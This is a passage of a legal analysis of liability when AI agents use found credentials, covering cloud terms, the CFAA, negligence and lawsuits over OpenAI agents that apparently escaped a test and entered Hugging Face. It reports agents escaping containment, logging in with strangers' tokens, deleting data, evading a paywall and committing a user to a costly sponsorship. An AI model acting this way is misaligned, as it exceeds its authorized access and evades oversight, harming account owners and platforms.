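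California's suit of November 16 is the first by a state over the intrusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought it under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a login. He alleges that the company "knowingly" developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed, which is an allegation about general danger and falls well short of intent to enter Hugging Face. Even so, the case may produce the evidence that a criminal case would need. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. If the case survives, his lawyers will be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath about when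 they first saw the agents leave the test.

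## What cloud and platform contracts say

Intent usually doesn't matter in a contract claim. A company that breaks a promise is liable even if it took care and nobody on its staff meant to break it. A platform with a good contract claim would therefore not need to identify an employee who knew what an agent was doing. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. When an agent uses a found credential, the credential's owner has usually agreed to more than anyone else involved, though the owner's only mistake may have been leaving a key in the wrong file.

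### Who answers for an account

Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", except activity caused by AWS's breach of the agreement. Google Cloud (2026) holds the customer responsible for "any use of its Account", and GitHub holds users responsible for all "activity that occurs under your Account". Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make each user "solely responsible for any action taken with your Account".

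| Provider and date of terms | The user's duty to protect credentials | Limit on what the provider can owe |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 1, 2026 | Secure the account; don't sell or transfer keys | What the customer paid in the past 12 months for the service that caused the claim |
| Google Cloud, June 1, 2026 | Secure passwords and keys; report misuse promptly | Fees paid in the past 12 months, or $5,000 for free services |
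| GitHub, April 27, 2026 | Secure the account and password; report misuse promptly | No dollar figure, but GitHub excludes most kinds of loss, including from unauthorized access |
| Hugging Face, September 15, 2022 | Keep the password confidential; report misuse immediately | Payments in the past 12 months, or $50 for a free service, with exceptions for serious misconduct |

These terms make the customer "responsible" only to the provider. The customer pays the bill, and the provider can suspend the account because of what an intruder did there. The terms don't make the customer guilty of the intruder's crime, and other law determines whether the customer owes anything to people whose data leaked.

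These clauses don't help the intruder either. An operator would have a weak argument that a platform consents to anybody's use because it bills the owner for it. AWS distinguishes between activity the customer authorized and activity the customer didn't, and separately refuses responsibility for "unauthorized access to your account".

Credential owners have some room to dispute responsibility under these contracts. Hugging Face's clause on accounts covers any action, but its clause on content covers use by a person or entity "that you have authorized under your Account". The six people whose tokens OpenAI's agents used on May 26 had not authorized anyone. Courts usually read an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it, so those users could argue that the narrower clause governs the file an agent added to one of their repositories.

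AWS's customer agreement treats customers as having done anything they let or help another person or entity do with the services, including anything they "facilitate". A customer who publishes a live key has arguably facilitated whatever others do with it. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that AWS kept this clause in a newer version of the agreement dated August 14, 2026.

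### Secrecy and shared responsibility

Cloud companies call the way they divide security work with customers "shared responsibility". Roughly, the provider protects the machines and the software that runs the service, while the customer looks after its own settings, passwords and keys. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but it doesn't promise to detect unusual use of a key. Customers agree to configure the services properly and keep backups.

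Under this division, the customer is responsible for the misplaced token in the PocketOS deletion, but Railway chose to give the token wide scope and to make deletion instant. Standard terms like these give customers little basis for complaint when a provider designs its permissions badly.

It is hard to tell from cloud and platform contracts whether a customer may give a credential to an AI agent. Hugging Face forbids users to disclose their passwords to any third party, but that rule may not cover access tokens, which are meant to be given to software. AWS lets customers disclose private keys to "agents and subcontractors performing work on your behalf". The word "agents" almost certainly has its older legal meaning here, so the clause might cover the vendor that runs an AI agent but not the AI agent itself. GitHub allows only one person to use each login. An employee who lends her login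 to an AI agent probably hasn't broken that rule, since the agent isn't a person, but she probably has if a colleague is directing the agent.

Most of these rules apply to the owner, and few rules in the main terms directly forbid a stranger to use a credential they find. GitHub's acceptable use policies come closest, forbidding users to use its servers to gain unauthorized access to any account, device or network. AWS and Google both prohibit using their services in a way "intended to avoid incurring fees", which fits running up a bill on somebody else's key. That wording again makes intent relevant, although contract law doesn't normally require it.

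### Terms for customers who run agents

Companies that sell AI agents pass much of the risk to their customers in the same way. Google, which is both an AI lab and a cloud provider, has called its main set of tools for building agents the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform since April 2026, according to Google Cloud's log of changes to its terms. Customers must indemnify Google, meaning they must defend it and pay any damages, when an outsider sues over an application they built or host there. Google promises to defend customers only against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property.

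Suppose a customer's agent finds a stranger's token, logs in and deletes files, and the stranger sues Google. The customer would have to cover Google's losses, even though Google trained the model that tried the token. The 12-month cap wouldn't limit what the customer owes, because Google's terms exempt indemnities from it.

The customer has one argument against indemnifying Google. Neither side's indemnity covers claims that arise from combining the indemnifying party's technology with materials that party didn't provide. Google presumably wrote this exclusion with patent disputes in mind, but a customer could say that the claim arose from combining its application with Google's model. Google would fight this argument hard, because if a court accepted it, Google would lose much of the protection it gets from the customer's indemnity.

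GitHub's terms for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, require users to review, test and validate its output before using it, and users' indemnity extends to that output. The review requirement makes sense for a suggested line of code, which a programmer can read before accepting. But an agent that runs its own commands uses its output before anyone has reviewed it, unless its operator has kept the setting that asks for approval each time.

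GitHub also allows "machine accounts", which a human must set up and which perform only automated tasks. Several people may direct such an account, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions." This rule is sensible for an agent that logs in as itself, but it fails when the agent uses someone else's token. When Anthropic's model opened a pull request with a colleague's login, for example, GitHub's wording would make the colleague responsible.

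These clauses only divide the cost between companies and their customers. They can't stop a stranger from suing a lab, and an indemnity from a freelancer with no money is worth little to Google. A lab that tests its own agents has no customer to pass the cost to.

### Whom the terms bind

The terms always bind the credential owner, because the owner accepted them to get the account. They may also bind the lab or operator if it has its own account with the same platform.

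OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer when its agents broke in, and had agreed to use the services "in strict compliance" with Hugging Face's terms and all applicable laws. It could argue that its agents weren't using OpenAI's account when they logged in with other people's tokens. Bright Data, a web-scraping company, won on a similar argument in 2024. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court allowed "logged-off" scraping of Meta's public pages. Meta's terms governed people using their accounts, and Bright Data had collected the pages without logging in.

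But the comparison isn't very good. OpenAI's agents did log in, though as someone else, and Hugging Face defines a user as any person or company that accesses its services, with or without an account. A lab shouldn't be able to escape its own contract by using someone else's credentials.

Operators with no account on the platform have a better defense. Hugging Face treats anyone "accessing, using or purchasing" its services as having agreed to its terms, but American courts don't enforce terms against visitors who had no reasonable notice of them. New York law governs Hugging Face's terms, and the main precedent from the federal appeals court there, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), also involved automated software. Verio's programs queried Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day to find sales leads. Each answer included the conditions of use, but only after the data. Verio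 argued that it couldn't have agreed to conditions it hadn't yet seen.

The judges said that seeing the conditions only after a query might excuse the first one, but Verio came back daily and admitted that it knew the conditions. They compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand and only then sees the sign with the price. He may owe nothing for the first apple, but he can't keep taking apples every day without paying. Under this reasoning, a lab without an account probably isn't bound by a platform's terms when its agent tries a token there once and nobody at the lab has heard of the service. The lab has a much weaker excuse after the platform writes to complain.

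Contracts leave a larger gap between the credential owner and the operator, who usually have no contract with each other. Even if an agent's use of a stranger's key breaks the operator's own agreement with AWS, the stranger can't enforce that agreement, because it gives third parties no rights except under its indemnities. Google has a similar clause. Hugging Face's terms have no such exclusion, but New York courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties clearly meant it to benefit that person.

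A business that hires a vendor and gives the vendor's agent a login to its accounts can write its own contract terms, setting out which records the agent may open, who pays if it uses a credential nobody gave it, and how quickly the vendor must report such use. Whether breaking these limits is also a computer crime remains uncertain, but the business can claim breach of contract either way.

### Why a breach is usually not a crime

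Breaking a contract normally harms only the other party, who can sue. Legislatures decide what counts as a crime. Breaking a workplace policy was not enough for a federal offense in *Van Buren*, and neither was breaking terms of use in *Power Ventures*. The same login can be both a breach of contract and a crime, but the government has to prove the crime separately.

Platforms have still gained a lot of power from their terms. Pattison and colleagues describe these terms as a kind of private regulation, which platforms use alongside technical barriers. They argue that existing law and terms give platforms "practically unlimited discretion to block agent access", and Amazon's objection to Comet illustrates this complaint. They propose that users entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent in their place, that agents and platforms should be open about what they are doing,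 and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm.

Pattison and colleagues justify the agent's access by the user's own right to access the system. That is reasonable when the user supplies the credentials, but it would not justify an agent's use of credentials it finds. A user whose agent finds a stranger's token has no right of access to pass on.

Contract damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The loss must have been foreseeable when the parties made the contract, and the claimant must prove it with reasonable certainty and take reasonable steps to limit it. Courts rarely add punitive damages. A platform can also close the account or ask a court for an order against further breaches. In its dispute with hiQ, LinkedIn got more from its contract than from the CFAA. The trial court found that hiQ had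 broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and an order to stop scraping.

Hugging Face might do worse against OpenAI, because its own standard terms limit both sides' liability. Neither party can recover from the other for indirect losses or lost data, and neither can owe more than the customer paid Hugging Face in the previous 12 months, or $50 if the claim relates to a free service. OpenAI could rely on this clause unless the two companies signed a separate agreement, which would take priority. Because the limit applies "in any circumstance", OpenAI might also try to use it against claims that aren't based on the contract.

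Hugging Face's liability cap doesn't apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness, or willful or criminal misconduct. Many critics think OpenAI was reckless. Recklessness isn't enough for unauthorized access under the CFAA, but it could remove this cap, which might otherwise be as low as $50. It is less clear whether recklessness also removes the ban on recovering indirect losses, because that ban is in a separate paragraph. However, New York courts generally don't let a grossly negligent party rely on such limits. A lab that never agreed to the terms wouldn't have breached them, but it couldn't rely on the cap either.

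Hugging Face's users must indemnify the company for claims arising from "any other party's use of any Service with your credentials", unless the company's own serious misconduct caused them. On paper, the May 26 token owners could owe Hugging Face money if a third party sued it over what OpenAI's agents did in their accounts. It would be strange for Hugging Face to pursue them when it knows who ran the agents. The exceptions to the liability cap also don't include indemnities, so somebody with a free account could argue that they owe at most $50.

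### A $40,000 cloud bill

Suppose a small design firm stores its files with AWS and pays $500 a month. An employee publishes code that contains an access key. Another company has told its AI agent to finish a large data analysis by Monday. The agent finds the key, rents powerful servers on the design firm's account and finishes on time. AWS's charges for the servers come to $40,000.

AWS bills the firm for the servers. Under the account clause, the firm is responsible for them even though it never authorized them, unless AWS broke the agreement, and billing for servers that ran doesn't break it. The firm must pay "without setoff or counterclaim", so it can't hold back money because it thinks AWS should have noticed the odd traffic. AWS may charge interest of 1.5% a month on a late payment, or $600 for the first month. If a thief had used the firm's credit card instead, federal law would have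 limited the firm's liability for the unauthorized purchases to $50. No similar federal rule protects the owner of a cloud key.

If the firm wants to dispute the bill, it must normally go to arbitration, because American customers agree to that when they open an account. Even if it proved that AWS was at fault, it couldn't recover much, because AWS's liability is capped at what the firm paid over the previous year for the service that gave rise to the claim. The firm paid AWS $6,000 in that year, but it had paid for storage and never rented a server, so AWS could argue that the cap is zero. The bill itself has no such cap.

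The result would be similar at Google Cloud. The firm would have to dispute the charge before the payment was due, and Google gives credit only for billing errors that are its own fault. Google tightened its terms again in September 2026. It can now bill for the full month's usage when it detects "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to avoid fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). A firm in this position should report the intrusion quickly, if only so that Google doesn't mistake the intruder's behavior for the firm's own.

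The firm will ask AWS to reduce the bill. Cloud companies often forgive part of a bill like this once the customer has cancelled the key and secured the account, but AWS's customer agreement doesn't require it to. Suppose AWS credits $30,000, and the firm pays a consultant $6,000 to trace what happened and replace its other keys.

| | No credit | $30,000 credit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays AWS for the agent's servers | $40,000 | $10,000 |
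| Firm pays the consultant | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Firm's total loss | $46,000 | $16,000 |
| Charges AWS gives up | $0 | $30,000 |

The firm's next step is a claim against the company that ran the agent. The firm has no contract with that company and can't enforce the company's contract with AWS, so it would have to sue under the CFAA or tort law. The consultant's fee alone would exceed the CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold. The server bill is less certain to count as loss, because the agent ran extra machines without damaging anything. The company would argue that the firm lost only $16,000 after the credit. The firm might answer that AWS meant the credit to help the firm, not the company that caused the bill, an argument that many states accept in civil injury cases.

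AWS could seek the other $30,000 from the company. If the company has its own AWS account, AWS can cite the ban on avoiding fees, though it would have to show that the company intended to avoid them. A simpler argument is that the company received $30,000 of computing that nobody has paid for and should not keep the benefit. AWS may decide that the amount is too small to justify the legal fees.

If the agent ran on another company's model, the firm might also sue the lab that supplied it. Under terms like Google's, the lab would pass the claim back to the company that set the agent to work. That company would then bear the cost, provided the firm can identify it. AWS's records will show which key the agent used and the internet addresses it connected from, but those addresses may belong only to another rented server.

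## Civil claims against the lab and the operator

The design firm with the $40,000 cloud bill has no contract with the company whose agent ran it up. Most people whose accounts an agent enters are in the same position, so they need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract. The CFAA and its state counterparts let some victims sue an intruder, but they require a state of mind that victims will struggle to prove against a lab. Negligence law covers harm that strangers cause through carelessness, but usually not losses that are only financial.

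### What a private plaintiff must show under § 1030(g)

Section 1030(g) allows a suit only against "the violator", so a victim has to prove the same intentional access that a prosecutor would. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also requires that the conduct involve one of five harms. Nearly everyone relies on a loss of at least $5,000, because the other four (interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers) are rare in these cases. A plaintiff who relies on that loss can recover only economic damages, not compensation for distress. The two-year deadline for suing can run from the day the victim discovers the damage, which helps someone who first hears of a login months later.

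Prosecutors, unlike private plaintiffs, can rely on damage to ten or more computers in a year and can add up losses from related conduct on different computers. This makes a lawsuit harder for the six people whose Hugging Face tokens agents used on May 26. Each probably spent an hour or two cancelling a token and checking an account. They could argue that their losses count together because all six accounts sit on one company's system, but they would still need to average about $833 each to reach the $5,000 minimum.

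The statute defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems to their earlier condition. Lost revenue and other consequential losses count only if an interruption of service caused them. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit counted the hours that Facebook's employees spent analyzing and responding to the intrusion. The same court held in *Andrews v. Sirius XM Radio* (2019) that the lost value of the plaintiff's personal information did not count, because the definition is about harm to computers.

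Suppose an agent finds a token in code published by a small company that sells recorded language courses. The agent uses it to log in to the company's storage and copies the recordings. The staff notice the traffic, take the website offline for nine hours, and replace every key.

| Item | Cost | Does it count toward the $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trace what the agent did (45 hours at $80) | $3,600 | Yes, as damage assessment |
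| Staff replace 30 keys and passwords (12 hours at $80) | $960 | Yes, as a cost of responding |
| Sales lost while the site was offline | $4,200 | Yes, as revenue lost through an interruption |
| Students who cancel after reading about the break-in | $5,500 | Probably not, since the outage didn't drive them away |
| Better monitoring software | $6,000 | Probably not, since the company didn't have it before |
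| Cost of making the copied recordings | $150,000 | No, since the company still has them |

The countable loss is $8,760, which is above the $5,000 federal minimum, so the company can sue. Without the outage, the loss would be $4,560 and the federal claim would fail, even though the agent had copied recordings that cost $150,000 to make. The defendant will therefore argue that the outage shouldn't count because the company took its own site offline. The company should win that argument if a careful business would have done the same, since the statute covers reasonable costs.

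Once it meets the threshold, the company may be able to recover more than $8,760. The Ninth Circuit held in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004) that economic damages can include lost business and goodwill, which might cover the revenue lost from students who cancelled. For the recordings, the company would have a stronger claim under copyright law, which doesn't require proof that the copier meant to infringe.

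### The bar on suing over negligent design

The last sentence of § 1030(g) rules out private suits for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware." In 1999, laptop owners sued Toshiba under the CFAA over faulty floppy-disk controllers, and Toshiba settled for around $2 billion. Congress added the sentence in 2001, apparently to keep the CFAA from being used for product-defect claims.

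Most complaints about the labs sound like complaints about design. Critics object that OpenAI trained its models in a way that rewarded probing, or that its test environment failed to contain them. A model is software on any ordinary reading, and so is most of a test environment. KQED reported that the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service inside OpenAI's research network. A victim who sued under the CFAA because OpenAI should have built something sturdier would face the statute's bar on negligent-design claims.

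The victim has to argue instead that OpenAI itself entered the account, using agents it was running at the time. Starting a test, leaving it on and failing to look at the logs are ways of operating software, which the bar does not mention. Switching off the models' safeguards is harder to classify, because one lawyer could call it a decision about how to run the test and another a decision about how to configure the software.

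The CFAA's bar on negligent-design claims matters most for a lab that only designs a model and sells it for others to run. If a court also follows the Ninth Circuit's view that a shopping agent's user is the one who gains access, a CFAA claim against such a lab has almost no chance of success. But the bar applies only to suits under § 1030(g), so it doesn't affect negligence or product liability claims under state law. It also doesn't protect a developer that deliberately designs an agent to break into other people's systems.

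### California's computer crime law

California's equivalent, section 502 of its Penal Code, is more favorable to victims. It sets no minimum loss, so the language company could sue over its $4,560. An owner can recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, even if the check finds no changes. The court can also award attorney's fees and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. The plaintiff has three years to sue.

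State of mind is also easier to prove in California, because the main offenses require only that the defendant acted "knowingly". Pooled knowledge or willful blindness might be enough there, though neither can prove the intentional access that the CFAA requires.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took data without permission, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code. LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI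 Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this section, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers operators as well as labs. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that defendants can still raise other defenses, such as that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

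OpenAI will probably argue that nobody there knew about the logins when they happened. Nobody knew because the agents were acting by themselves, so LASST may respond that OpenAI is really blaming its agents, a defense that section 1714.46 forbids. OpenAI has the stronger argument. Section 502 requires the plaintiff to prove knowledge, and a company that points out missing proof isn't raising a defense. Section 1714.46 doesn't relieve the plaintiff of that burden.

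LASST also has a more basic problem, because Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and the break-in was at Hugging Face. LASST, a nonprofit, will have to explain why it can sue.

### Negligence, from duty to damages

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove what anyone intended.

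People generally owe strangers reasonable care when their own activities create a risk of physical harm, but they seldom have to protect strangers from someone else's crime. A lab would therefore want a court to treat its agent as a separate person. That argument will probably fail because the law doesn't recognize an agent as a person, and in California, Assembly Bill 316 blocks much the same argument. If it fails, the agent's login is a result of the lab's or the operator's own activity.

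Foreseeability is harder because, according to Yao (2026) in *Acting with AI*, neither the developer nor the user can predict which steps an agent will take. Security experts told Fortune (2026) that nobody can foresee an advanced system's every move. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The owner of a loose dog, for example, need not have foreseen whom it would bite. Yao accepts that a court could treat misbehavior by agents as foreseeable in this sense, but thinks that this only establishes a duty and doesn't help divide the blame among several defendants.

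What counts as foreseeable changed quickly in 2026. OpenAI had told the models in its July test to pursue "advanced exploitation" and "complex attack paths", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). The models carried out the kind of break-in they were told to attempt, but against the wrong target. The May 13 login, by an agent looking for a protein file, was much harder to foresee. By autumn, no lab could claim that such a login was hard to foresee. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations by September 30. A small business that bought an agent could still plead ignorance for a while, though less convincingly as news coverage grew.

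Courts sometimes judge precautions by a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose that watching the agents' network traffic around the clock during a five-day hacking test would cost a lab $60,000, and that an escape would do $2 million of damage to other people. Skipping the watch is then negligent if the chance of an escape is above 3%. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $20,000 and the lab may reasonably skip the watch. If earlier escapes have shown the chance to be nearer 10%, the expected harm is $200,000 and skipping it is negligent.

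So earlier incidents help a plaintiff prove breach as well as foreseeability. OpenAI could defend its containment by pointing out that nobody had known of the flaw its agents exploited. That is a fair argument, but it does little to excuse poor monitoring, since somebody watching the logs would have seen the agents on the internet however they got there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that constant monitoring "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". It also wouldn't help OpenAI much if other labs were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, though most tugs had none.

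A claim that an operator was careless would depend on smaller things, such as whether it limited the agent's access and left on the setting that makes the agent ask for approval. Alston & Bird advises companies to keep logs of agents' permissions, prompts and approvals, and a plaintiff would ask to see those logs.

The credential owner's mistake complicates causation. An event can have several legal causes, so publishing a live token does not necessarily defeat the owner's claim, though the lab will argue that she caused her own loss. A thief who crashes an unlocked car with the keys left inside is liable, even if the driver may also be. Causation is also hard to prove in practice, because several strangers may have used the same public token and its owner sees only odd activity from unfamiliar internet addresses. Platform records may help, and a notice from OpenAI would help a great deal.

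Most of these claims fail on the last element. Courts generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. In 2015 a gas storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began a leak that lasted for months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not injured them or their property. The court worried that there would be no sensible place to limit liability, since a financial loss to one business spreads to others.

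A company that pays staff to trace a login and replace keys has also lost only money. Deleting or corrupting files is more like property damage, although courts disagree about that. If the PocketOS agent had deleted a stranger's database, the stranger would have had perhaps the best negligence claim of any victim so far. Someone whose files an agent only copied has a weak claim. Some courts let customers sue a business for losing their data, because they entrusted it with the data, but the owner of a found token has not entrusted the lab with anything.

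Staff hours count as loss under the CFAA, but victims can't easily prove the intent that the statute requires. Victims don't have to prove intent in negligence, where those hours count for little.

### Product liability and trespass to chattels

Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if a defect in its product injures someone or damages their property. People who didn't buy the product can sue too. Plaintiffs have begun to bring these claims against chatbot makers. Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), which predates the July intrusion, alleges defective design and failure to warn, both as strict liability and as negligence. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims proceed against Character.AI, treating its chatbot app as a product.

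The main obstacle to a strict liability claim against OpenAI is that it never put the main model behind the intrusion on the market. Strict liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products, so it fits a purchased agent far better. A victim of a purchased agent might cite OpenAI's own preliminary finding that its models attack infrastructure far less with the instructions and software its customers get. That looks like evidence that a safer design existed, but it also suggests that OpenAI already sells the safer version. A victim with only financial losses faces much the same rule as in negligence. The EU has rewritten its product liability law to cover software expressly.

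Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with somebody's movable property, and courts have extended it to computers. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) shows its limits most clearly. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticizing the company to thousands of its employees. The California Supreme Court ruled for him because the messages had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. An agent that logs in, reads some files and leaves has done no more harm to the machine than Hamidi did. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant meant to interfere with the property, though not that he meant to cause harm, which again raises the problem of finding a person who chose the login.

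Even the trespass claim over the computing power the agent used is more naturally AWS's than the design firm's. The firm was billed for that computing power, but the servers belonged to AWS.

### Dividing fault between the lab and the operator

A lab that tests its own agent has few others to share the blame with, but it might blame an outside evaluator or whoever left the credential exposed. According to the Independent Tribune, Meta blamed one of its incidents on Irregular, a company that tests models for it, saying that a misconfiguration had inadvertently given the model internet access. A victim could sue both companies, and they could sue each other.

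When an operator uses an agent bought from a lab, both have a chance to prevent the login. The operator chooses the task, which files the agent can access and whether to approve each command. The lab trained the agent and knows more about its behavior than any customer could. Anthropic's published remark about Claude Opus 4.6 and authentication tokens would help a plaintiff prove what Anthropic knew, but it would also support an argument by Anthropic that it had warned its customers.

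Suppose a marketing company's purchased agent finds a stranger's token and deletes $50,000 worth of the stranger's data. A California jury puts 70% of the fault on the company, which had switched off approvals, and 30% on the lab. The stranger can collect the whole $50,000 from either, because California makes each defendant liable for all the economic damages. If the lab pays, it can recover $35,000 from the company. An indemnity like the one in Google's terms might also let it recover the other $15,000, so that it would lose money only if the company couldn't pay. But California courts want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

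Yao suggests a different way to split the fault, based on the log of what the user and the agent did. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc (about $31,000) sponsorship. He had asked for access to the event, but nobody had shown him this expensive way of getting it. Yao thinks it matters whether the harmful step was part of a plan the user shared or something the agent chose without consulting him.

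Most logins with found credentials would fall on the agent's side of that line. Yao compares such drift to the old rule that an employer answers for a delivery driver's small detour but not for a trip the driver takes for his own purposes. The driver can be sued for that trip, but an agent cannot be sued, so Yao would turn to strict product liability, which would fall on the developer. This seems fairer to the man who only wanted a report than making every operator answer for every command, but it would be too generous to the freelancer who told his agent to use any login it could find. Yao also proposes that developers build agents that check their limits, confirm important steps with the user and keep good logs. Such an agent would ask the user before trying a stranger's token.

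### The lawsuits and investigations so far

Hugging Face, the victim with the largest losses, has not sued, and Delangue said in August that he had no plans to. Instead, he asked OpenAI to publish its agents' logs and make a $100 million commitment, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Most of the pressure has come from people whose computers the agents did not access.

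Besides awarding damages, a court can order a defendant to change its behavior, which is what the nonprofits want. LASST is asking for an order to prevent further hacks (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). On November 12, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026) cites an attempted attack on the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. The groups want to block further frontier development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

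California's unfair competition law suits this kind of case because a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, but the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can count staff time it diverts to deal with the problem. Even so, it will be far harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry than to require better containment.

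California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show a loss of his own, which makes his suit the most serious of the three. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of endangering state and private computer systems. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, or $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Neither sum is large for OpenAI, so the orders on testing matter more than the penalties.

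As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these claims, and no lab appears to have announced a settlement with a victim. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still legally unsettled, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

### The case for the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Axios reported that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the agency plans to make senior executives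 testify. The FTC has not sued either company over the break-ins.

Some of the people Johnson interviewed think the agency could treat break-ins by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, decide who "accessed" anything or find $5,000 of loss. It can also add up small harms to many people, such as when thousands of users each have to replace a token.

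Two appeals court decisions support the idea. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), after hackers broke into a hotel chain's computers three times, the Third Circuit held that the agency could pursue poor security as an unfair practice. The injured consumers were the hotel's own guests. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is more useful because the people whose tokens OpenAI's agents used were not acting as OpenAI's customers. Neovi ran a website where anyone could create a check drawn on any bank account with very little verification, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The Ninth Circuit held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice even though others had written the checks.

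A deception case would rest on what the labs told the public. To determine whether a company advertised careful testing while its staff ignored the logs, the agency would compare the company's marketing materials with its internal documents. The agency has now asked for both.

The FTC's remedies are weaker than its legal theory. Under its general statute, it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It must first get an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. The order must also be specific. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable security without saying what the company had to do. An order telling a lab to keep its agents under reasonable control would probably fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to specify precautions such as cutting tests off from the internet,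 monitoring logs in real time and telling victims promptly.

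## What the credential owner and the platform may owe

The FTC has brought cases against companies that leaked credentials. Carelessness with a key is not a crime, and it doesn't make a stranger's login lawful. But a key often protects data about other people, such as a company's customers, and those people may have claims against whoever leaked the key and against the platform that accepted it.

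### Uber's cloud key

In 2014 a hacker found Uber's Amazon key on a public GitHub page and used it to get the names and license numbers of about 110,000 drivers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Reissuing Expanded Data Security Settlement with Uber* (2018). The key gave access to so much because, as ZwillGen recounts, all of Uber's programs and engineers shared it, and it had full administrative powers. Uber had also left the data unencrypted.

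The FTC accused Uber of deception. Uber had told the public that it monitored employees' access to customer data and kept the data reasonably secure, and the agency alleged that it did neither. They agreed to settle in August 2017.

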